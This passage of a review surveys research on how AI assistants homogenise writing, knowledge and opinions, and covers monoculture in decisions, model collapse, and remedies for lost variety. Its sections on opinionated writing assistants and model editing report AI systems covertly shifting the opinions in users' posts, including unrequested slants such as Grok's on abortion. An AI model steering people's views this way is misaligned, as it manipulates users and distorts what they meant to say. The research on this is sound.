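The students may have remembered particular ideas from ChatGPT, or they may have learned a general way of approaching such tasks. Remembered ideas would matter mainly for similar tasks, while a learned approach could make people's work more alike on new ones. De Rooij and Biskjaer examined studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had used AI, and found signs that the similarity carried over. Few studies had tested this, and Dolan quotes the researchers as calling the evidence "preliminary".

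## Changes in published writing since ChatGPT

Researchers studying published writing usually have to infer from the text or its date whether the writer used AI, whereas in an experiment they know. But published writing lets them study what people wrote for their own purposes over several years. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets in three linked studies. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

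### Stories, local news and research abstracts

The first study followed three kinds of writing month by month from January 2018. It covered 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 preprints on computational linguistics and computer vision. The researchers scored each text's complexity and calculated the variance of the scores within each month. A low variance means that the texts were about equally complex, regardless of subject.

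| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | Sudden change at its release | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling nearly three times as fast |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |

Variance declined in all three datasets after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper and Scimex's summary for journalists, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), also describe a sharp drop at the release itself, but that drop was statistically significant only for Patch. The estimate for Reddit was a non-significant rise. For the research abstracts, about a third of the later decline continues the earlier trend.

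The researchers then estimated how many texts AI had written, using a detector called Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. They tested whether the flagged share in earlier months helped to predict the variance better than its own past values alone. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but they detected no link to AI use for Patch, the only dataset with a sudden drop.

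Sourati and colleagues suggest that Patch writers may be imitating AI-influenced text they read elsewhere. The test found no link, but this is weak evidence either way, because the Patch data ends in November 2023 and the test had to estimate dozens of coefficients from 71 months of data.

### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

The researchers tested the effect of AI directly by having three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance of writing complexity changed under two of the prompts.

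| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and the drop was significant in ten. The paper's summary gives a range of 21–50% for the significant reductions, but its table includes one of 18%. In the other case, Llama made the abstracts more varied when asked only to correct them. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may edit more lightly or more heavily.

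The models changed the content very little. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewritten text was above 0.95. In this experiment, the texts therefore lost variety in style rather than ideas, as one would expect from a request to polish a finished text.

Heavier use of AI can also change the content of writing. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* quotes an NBC News report on research by Google and several universities, in which people who relied heavily on AI gave answers that differed in meaning from those of people who used it little or not at all. However, the heavy users' answers could have shifted in meaning without becoming more alike.

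### Clues about the author

How people write also carries information about who they are. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, politics and personality from people's original texts, then applied the same classifiers to versions that the models had rewritten. The table gives the average F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect.

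| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

Before rewriting, the classifiers did only modestly better than guessing. Rewriting lowered their scores by five to nine points, which removed about 85% of their advantage over guessing for age and between 36% and 52% for the other traits.

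The errors were also systematic. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often labelled the authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. An assistant may therefore make people's writing more like that of one kind of author, much as AI suggestions shifted Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns.

These results don't establish that the clues are gone, because the classifiers were trained only on unedited texts. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might find new clues and recover some of the lost accuracy.

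The third study looked at individual words that psychologists associate with particular traits. Some associations weakened a lot. The difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words, for example, shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. But the paper counts an association as lost once it is no longer statistically significant, and some "lost" associations barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use went from 0.064 to 0.055. A stronger correlation, between neuroticism and negative emotion words, did not weaken (0.190 before and 0.199 after).

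### Favoured words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the vocabulary of assistants in news articles. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had it write the rest. He then compared these endings with the real ones to list the words that the model overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

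The lists had a lot in common. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. Juzek suggests that a model may learn such preferences mostly from English and carry them into other languages.

He then tracked the 20 most overused content words in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. Comparison words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian but fell by 33.2% in Persian. Extending the lists to 50 words per language reduced the average increase to 9.9%.

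A 25% increase in words this rare makes little difference to a reader. "Emphasize" appeared in only 16 of the human endings, which covered about 1.2 million tokens, so that increase would add roughly four uses to the same amount of text.

The spread of some words does not establish that articles are becoming more alike. Juzek makes this point about whole languages and notes that AI-favoured vocabulary has grown in English news, but the evidence for homogenisation there is still unclear.

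### More papers, with more similar content

Evidence about ideas comes mainly from science and education. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a *Nature* feature, describes a study of more than 400,000 papers indexed in the Web of Science. After ChatGPT's release, authors each published more papers, and the papers became more similar in content and style.

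The rise in output is consistent with AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), which reports that scientists who adopt language models for writing become more productive. But a rise in both output and similarity does not establish that AI caused the similarity. Authors who publish more may be dividing their work into smaller, overlapping papers, and many fields may have turned to the same fashionable subjects, such as AI.

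Grant applications provide a more direct link to AI. Коваленко (2026), in *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ*, summarises a *Times Higher Education* article on about 6,000 applications to two American funding agencies and 131,000 approved grants. Applications with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to projects that had already received funding. However, researchers with conventional ideas may be more willing to let AI write for them, in which case the ideas would have been similar anyway.

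*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares 372,793 personal statements written for four American universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a wider vocabulary, but the ideas within each essay were less varied and the essays were more alike. Olmo 3's stories changed in the same way during post-training.

The changes were especially large among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. AI is one possible reason. Another is the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision to restrict the use of race in admissions, which may have changed what some applicants chose to write about.

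### Separating AI from other trends

The kinds of word that become more common can help distinguish AI use from a change of subject. Kobak and colleagues found 454 words that were far more frequent in scientific literature in 2024 than in any other year since 2010, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Most were verbs and adjectives that reflect a style of writing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, only about 190 words rose in this way, mostly nouns related to the subject, such as "lockdown" and "mask". Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reports that the researchers used the 2024 words to estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts, or about 200,000 papers.

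Other researchers try to identify individual texts written with AI. Kusumegi (2025) compared the word frequencies of abstracts from before 2023 with those of the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, and used the differences to pick out later abstracts that AI had probably helped to write. Such methods find text that resembles a model's writing, whether or not a model wrote it. If people's own writing became more conventional for reasons unrelated to AI, it would also become more predictable, and a detector like Binoculars might flag more of it. Detected AI use and uniformity would then rise together.

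*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English* (2025) found that scientific writing from outside the United States moved closer to American scientific writing after ChatGPT's release, with no such trend beforehand. The shift was small but remained after adjustments for country, field and journal. The measure uses embeddings, so it could reflect changes in topic as well as language.

The same check can also provide evidence against AI as the cause. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and measures the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, then rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. The rise remained when the researchers removed phrases containing AI vocabulary, but it began three conferences before any author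 could have used ChatGPT. In 2026, when AI use was presumably at its highest, the share fell back to 0.39%. An earlier version of the measure also counted text added during the publisher's production process.

Such errors are harder to find in larger collections. Juzek excluded Hungarian because stray computer code had distorted the word counts. For the other languages, he had no record of which publication each sentence came from, so some of the changes may reflect a change in the mix of websites. Similarly, the monthly variances in Sourati and colleagues' study could change if different people began posting stories on the Reddit forum, even if nobody changed how they wrote.

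AI may affect the word choice even of people who don't use it, because they may start to use words they often read. Juzek cites studies that found AI-favoured words becoming more common in speech, including unscripted speech. He also found that many of these words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, so AI may have sped up existing trends.

Some convergence may be an improvement, since variance falls when weaker writers catch up with stronger ones. Kalay analysed more than a million abstracts and found that writing became more sophisticated after ChatGPT's release, most of all among authors whose names suggested that English was not their first language. But variance also falls when distinctive writers become more ordinary, so measuring variance alone cannot show which has happened.

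These studies concern the effect of AI assistants in general and do not isolate mode collapse. An assistant can make published writing more uniform without mode collapse. For example, if it shortened everyone's long sentences, sentence complexity would vary less even if the stories it wrote itself were as varied as a base model's. Isolating mode collapse would require comparing people who use a repetitive model with people who use a varied one, as Padmakumar and He did on a small scale with two versions of GPT-3.

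### Avoiding words associated with AI

刘 reports that a growing number of people deliberately avoid words and constructions associated with AI. Briefly's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* mentions writers who keep a distinctive style because they value authenticity over efficiency. Neither source gives measurements.

Juzek cites evidence that, in scientific writing, the words best known as signs of AI use may become less common after public attention, while other words that models favour continue to spread. The decline could mean that authors have stopped using AI, that they edit out the words they recognise, or that newer models use those words less often. Only the first explanation would mean that AI has less influence on the text.

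Avoiding marker words also makes AI use harder to measure, because a count based on a published list of them will miss people who have read the list. The drop in shared phrases at CHI in 2026 might reflect more careful editing, but it could equally be ordinary fluctuation.

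## Effects on knowledge, opinions and shared errors

Homogenisation could have more serious effects than a loss of variety in writing style if everyone who asks about a war or a political question receives the same facts and the same slant, or if many organisations rely on models that make the same mistakes.

### Counting the claims in models' answers

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims language models make on a given topic. They tested 27 tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, the newest of which was GPT-5. The 155 topics included general ones, such as nuclear weapons and free speech, and ones tied to 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, with and without extracts from web pages.

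Llama 3.1 70B broke the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims. A smaller model then grouped claims with the same meaning by checking whether each implied the other. Embeddings alone are not reliable for this, because they can give two opposite claims about the same person a similarity of 0.94.

The researchers calculated the effective number of claims on each topic as the exponential of the entropy. This number depends on how much text they collected, because a varied source keeps producing new claims long after a repetitive one has run out. They therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the chance that the next claim is already in the sample. For example, if 200 of 1,000 claims appear only once, the coverage is about 80%. They then trimmed the larger samples until all the models had the same coverage.

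For comparison, they took up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic, made in January 2026.

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with web extracts | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

The search results contained 18.7% more distinct claims than GPT-5's answers, so GPT-5's answers contained about 16% fewer than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison but keeps the percentage, saying that GPT-5's information is at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably wider than either figure, because the search samples had lower coverage than the models' samples and so missed more of the available claims.

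But the comparison may also overstate the range of facts that search users receive, because it includes all 40 pages, whereas people mostly open the first few results. If a million people search for the Falklands War and most read the same encyclopedia article, they may learn a narrower range of facts than the 40 pages contain. Measuring what people receive would require weighting each page by its number of readers and each chatbot answer by how often people ask for something similar.

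The count also includes false claims. A model that invents a different date for a battle every time would score higher than one that always gives the correct date. This complicates the finding that small models are more varied than large ones. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims, while small ones had 219 more and large ones 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models give narrower answers because they memorise more. Small models may also make more mistakes. Checking the accuracy of the claims that only small models make would help to separate these explanations.

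Giving models web extracts, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, raised the effective number of claims by about 70%. The gain varied between countries' topics and tended to be larger where the search results were more varied (the correlation across countries and general topics was 0.73). The search was run from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most.

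The researchers also matched models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more for five countries and the local one more for none. The requests were in English, so the result applies to people who ask in English. Someone asking about the same event in Korean or Portuguese might get a different selection of facts.

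### Knowledge collapse

Wright and colleagues take the term "knowledge collapse" from Peterson, who uses it for a process in which people increasingly get human knowledge through AI, which gives them a shrinking part of it. Unlike model collapse, this can happen without models getting worse, if people move from a wider source to a narrower one. On the figures above, replacing web search with an average model's memory would cut the range of claims by about 70%, while replacing it with GPT-5 would cut it by 16%.

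Newer models made more distinct claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. When Wright and colleagues applied the average-similarity measure from *Artificial Hivemind* to the same responses, most of this improvement disappeared, as did the effects of model size and retrieval. Studies that use only that measure could therefore miss real gains in the variety of facts.

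Knowledge collapse becomes less likely as models become more varied, and more likely as people rely on them more. Both trends are under way, but the study measured only the first. A model could also leave a fact out of nearly every general answer while still providing it to anyone who asks for it, so few people would know to ask.

### Writing assistants that argue for one side

A repeated argument can change what people believe as well as what they know. Mor Naaman's group at Cornell has tested this with writing assistants that favour one side of a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from text-davinci-002, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or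 that it is bad.

People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions in a later survey also shifted, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. The assistant moved the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. But convenience can't explain the whole effect, since the slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

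Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the group, with 2,582 participants in total. In one, GPT-3.5 suggestions favouring standardised tests moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

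About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes also moved towards the assistant's side. This suggests that seeing the text was enough to influence them. But people who reject every suggestion may differ from the comparison group in other ways, so this result is less secure than the main one.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure each person's change directly. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the views of those who wrote without it did not change. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change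 how you write*.

These experiments show that a one-sided assistant can shift opinions, at least briefly. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, so the results do not show how much ordinary assistants shift opinions. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. None of the experiments followed participants long enough to see whether the change lasted.

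An AI system can also influence people without giving arguments. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed.

### How models change opinions when they edit

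Ordinary models can also have a slant that nobody asked for. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. They used classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the scores before and after editing.

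On most topics, each model moved opinions in a consistent direction, and the different families mostly moved them in the same direction. The similarity between companies' models on open-ended requests therefore seems to extend to how they edit political views. Switching to another company's assistant may not help much to avoid a slant.

Part of the effect may be a general tendency towards approving language. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. This included posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the edits do not simply follow a party line. Making every post sound more enthusiastic would produce much the same pattern. Readers of the edited posts would still see more support for each position than the writers had expressed.

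Models' stated opinions only roughly predict how their edits shift the opinions in people's posts (the correlation was 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable views but tended to make people's posts less favourable. Testing only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss its effect on users' writing.

### One shared slant and many different ones

People have always been influenced by slanted newspapers and opinionated friends, but slants in opposite directions can cancel out across a population. Suppose 1,000 newspapers with equal readerships each shift their readers' views by five points on a 100-point scale, half in one direction and half in the other. The population's average view does not change. If everyone instead uses one assistant that shifts views by five points in the same direction, the average moves by five points, although no individual is more strongly influenced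 than before.

A shared shift in opinion can decide a close vote. If 48% of people support a proposal and another 4% are less than five points short of supporting it, a shared five-point shift in its favour gives it a majority. Shifts in opposite directions would roughly cancel out, provided that about as many people are just above the threshold for support as just below it. A shared slant is also harder to notice than the differing slants of newspapers, whose readers can compare what they have read.

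A shift of five points for everyone moves the average but does not make people more alike, since the distances between them stay the same. Opinions converge when the assistant pulls them towards a particular point. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent this with the formula

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *x* is the opinion a person intended to express, *ν* is the opinion the AI leaves unchanged, and *m* is a number between 0 and 1. A lower *m* means a stronger pull. With *m* at 0.9 and *ν* at 0.8, an opinion of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and an opinion of 0.8 stays the same. The gap between the two people shrinks from 0.60 to 0.54, and their average rises.

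The effect can grow as people read each other's edited posts. In the researchers' model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions they see in their neighbours' posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. If everyone has the same *λ* and everyone's posts carry the same total influence, the population's average opinion *x̄* settles where

*x̄* = *λx̄*₀ + (1 − *λ*)[*mx̄* + (1 − *m*)*ν*],

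with *x̄*₀ as the average original opinion. Solving for *x̄* gives a total shift of

*x̄* − *x̄*₀ = (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x̄*₀) × (1 − *λ*) / [*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)].

The first part, (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x̄*₀), is the average effect of editing everyone's opinion once. The fraction is the factor by which the network multiplies that effect. If the average starts at 0.5, with *m* and *ν* as above, one edit moves it by 0.03. If *λ* is 0.3, the network multiplies this by 1.9, and the average settles at about 0.56. If *λ* is 0.1, people hold less firmly to their original views, so the multiplier is 4.7 and the average reaches 0.64.

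Suppose that half the users, chosen at random, have an assistant that pulls towards 0.8 and the other half have one that pulls equally strongly towards 0.2. The two pulls average out at 0.5, and the population's average does not move. The edits and the network still draw people's opinions towards each other, but not towards a single company's slant.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. If a single edit has a small effect, the final shift may still be small. The simulations assume that the AI edits every post by the people who use it, and that readers never discount a post because it sounds like AI.

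### What developers say about their influence

One company's decision can affect many conversations at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this on X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds background to other people's posts. Using X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, they found that Grok supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They then removed the instructions one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

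More encouragingly, the company can remove a slant for everyone at once if it comes from one line of text, which nobody could do with a thousand newspapers. But someone has to find the slant first, and the researchers could run this test only because X publishes the instructions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a version of Anthropic's Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and they want people to be able to find and correct these "before they proliferate". They also report that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so a small change could alter answers on subjects the developers did not have in mind.

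OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company publishes how it intends its models to behave so that users, researchers and policymakers can inspect and debate it. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI includes the principle "Seek the truth together" and says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Products built on the same model can therefore lean in different ways, although people who never change the settings all get OpenAI's defaults.

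Both companies say these documents set goals that their models may not fully meet. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend, and finding out what the models do requires tests like the ones on post editing.

### Many decisions, one mistake

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The main concern is that their mistakes then affect the same people. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers whose screening programs each reject 20% of qualified people. If the programs make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the employers all use the same program, the chance is 20%.

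The table shows the results for 10,000 qualified applicants. In the second row, the five programs always agree on half of the applicants and judge the other half independently.

| Screening programs | Average wrong rejections per applicant | Applicants rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 20% error | 1 | 3 |
| Shared half the time, 20% error | 1 | 1,002 |
| Fully shared, 20% error | 1 | 2,000 |
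| Fully shared, 5% error | 0.25 | 500 |

In the first three rows, each employer makes as many mistakes as before, so no employer would notice a problem in its own records. Employers might still adopt the shared program in the last row because it makes a quarter as many mistakes, which benefits each of them. But it shuts 500 qualified people out everywhere, compared with 3 under the less accurate programs.

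Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this conflict in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build many products on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that they argued a shared base model passes its biases on to every product built on it.

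Monoculture can also have benefits. In work cited by *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Peng and Garg studied matching markets, such as those between applicants and employers. They found that monoculture can help applicants identify where they have a realistic chance, but that it makes outcomes more variable for some of them. But employers may be able to use different models without making more mistakes, because on many tasks several models are equally accurate but disagree about individual people.

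Shared mistakes can also create security risks. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that if programmers at many companies receive similar code from an assistant, their products may have similar vulnerabilities. An attacker who found one flaw could use it against all of them. This risk is hypothetical, and the damage would depend on how carefully each company reviews its code.

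### How closely models' errors match

Agents running the same language model tend to make similar but not identical mistakes, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this on 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that the errors of two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral, 0.68 for GLM4 and 0.59 for Llama.

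Correlated errors reduce the value of asking several agents. If *N* agents' errors vary equally and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N* times that of a single agent. The group is therefore worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this is about 1.4. Adding more agents barely helps, since the value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5.

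The group of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The paper describes the group as failing to match the single agent, but the margin of error on the group's score is 5.2 points, so it is safer to conclude that ten agents were no better than one. A company that has ten copies of a model review each other's work could be overconfident in the result when they all agree.

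Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, which limits how much switching between them protects users. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studies this problem. It is less clear how much of the agreement is due to the models themselves. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on what researchers assume about independent models, and on which models and questions they include.

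Assuming that all questions are equally hard can make independent models appear to share errors. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. If all questions were equally hard, independent models would both be wrong on only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so these two seem to fail together twice as often as independent models would. But suppose half the questions are easy and neither model gets them wrong, while each gets 40% of the hard ones wrong. Independent models would then both be wrong on 16% of the hard questions (0.4 × 0.4), which is 8% of all questions and matches the observed overlap.

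An applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects has the same problem whether the programs share a flaw or the application is hard to judge, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a wider range of models would help if the programs share an avoidable flaw, but not if the information in the application is too poor for any model to judge it well.

### Training on text from earlier models

Narrowing could compound if models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this risk in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. That year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid the collapse by adding generated data to the original human data rather than replacing the human data with it.

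As a simplified case, suppose a developer trains a model on 100 texts, has it write 100 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and keeps repeating the process. Even if each model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly, a text that appears once has a 37% chance of being left out of the next batch, and once left out it can never return. The chance that two texts drawn from the data differ falls by an average of 1% per round, to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

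If the developer keeps every earlier batch, each new one affects the data less. Adding the *k*th batch reduces that chance by an average of 1/(100*k*²) of its value. These losses shrink so quickly that more than 99% of the original variety remains, however many rounds follow.

Real datasets are so large that this kind of random loss would be slow for all but the rarest material. Mode collapse is a bigger threat because a collapsed model exaggerates whatever is already common. Suppose people choose one of two story endings 60% of the time, and each model's odds of choosing that ending are the odds in its training data raised to the power 1.1. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the common ending's share reaches 74% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. If half of the training text in every round is newly written by people with the original 60/40 split, the common ending's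 share of the model's output levels off at about 62%.

Keeping the old human text would not be enough in this example. As generated text accumulated, the human share of the data would shrink towards zero, and the exaggeration would slow but never stop. A steady supply of new human writing would prevent that, but only if people's choices did not drift towards the model's. That condition may not hold, since the students' work stayed similar after they stopped using ChatGPT.

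So far, the trend in models' factual claims does not suggest a runaway loop. The claims became more varied between 2022 and 2025, while AI text was spreading across the web, and a web search in January 2026 still found more distinct claims than any model produced. However, developers changed their training methods and chose their data more carefully over those years, which could have hidden a harmful effect.

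A similar loop can arise without any training. Models that retrieve web pages gain variety from them, but Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate those pages, because models would then be retrieving what other models had written. Having many different models may provide some protection, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concludes, though less if they all share the same preferences.

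How people use AI also matters. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study when reliance on AI could reduce human variation enough to slow cultural progress. It distinguishes people who ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves from those who leave most of the work to AI. This distinction fits the writing experiments, in which people who kept less AI text produced more varied work.

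### Preferences that resist uniformity

People do not simply copy what they see, which gives culture some protection. Alberto Acerbi argues in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction* (2025) that people reconstruct ideas as they pass them on, and change them in systematic ways. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (2025), Acerbi and De Courson show mathematically that even weak individual preferences determine where a culture settles when they act together with social influence.

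Suppose people choosing between two styles copy a randomly chosen person 95% of the time and follow their own preference the other 5%, and those preferences favour style A 30% of the time. Copying leaves A's share unchanged on average, so only the choices based on preference shift it. Even if everyone starts with A, its share eventually falls to 30%. A temporary fashion for the style a chatbot produces most often would fade in the same way.

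The influence of an assistant that keeps recommending A does not fade. If 1% of choices follow the assistant and 5% follow personal preference, A settles at about 42%. If the assistant's share rises to 5%, A settles at 65%. Personal preferences still prevent complete uniformity, but they no longer determine the outcome alone. They would do less to prevent uniformity if most people started with the same preferences, or if using the assistant gradually changed what people liked.

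Some people also want to be different and would abandon a style because it had become common, as writers do when they avoid words associated with AI. This works best when people can see something spreading, such as a favourite word or a character's name. It is much harder to avoid an idea that thousands of strangers have received in private conversations, or to notice a fact that all of their answers left out.

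## Methods for restoring variety

A writer can avoid a name that is widely known as a chatbot's favourite, but few people know which ideas other users receive. Most remedies therefore change the sampling settings, the prompt or the model's training, so that people get different answers without having to notice the problem.

### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the temperature works poorly once a model has concentrated its probability on one option. Jang and colleagues calculated that restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 between two options' scores would take a temperature near 17, while OpenAI's service allows at most 2. The required temperature is the gap divided by the natural logarithm of the desired odds, and 14/ln(7/3) is about 16.5.

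A higher limit would not help much, because a higher temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely. Suppose a model has 100,000 such tokens, each scoring 20 below the first option.

| Temperature | First option | Second option | All irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.02% | 82% |
| 17 | 0.003% | 0.001% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 17, the first two options have the right odds relative to each other, but the model almost never picks either of them. A cut-off such as top-p can remove the irrelevant tokens at a temperature of 2, but the first option then gets nearly all the probability again.

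Temperature has more effect where several tokens have similar scores, as often happens in longer texts. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 1.4 for poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the poems generally became more varied but worse. In Jang and colleagues' simulated surveys, a temperature of 1.5 raised the entropy of the answers by only 0.069, while varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the respondent's description raised it by 0.417.

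### Asking for several answers at once

With Zhang and colleagues' own method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. The model writes the five jokes and gives each a number, such as 0.18 or 0.07. The user or a program then draws one at random, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances. Someone who wants several ideas can keep the whole list.

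The method works because changing the request changes the most likely response. The most likely single joke may be the one about a coffee that got mugged, but the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. The method also uses tuned models' ability to describe distributions that they cannot sample from.

In their creative writing tests, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 texts per request and kept every item on the lists. The table gives semantic diversity, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models tested.

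| Task | One text per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities | Reasoning, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

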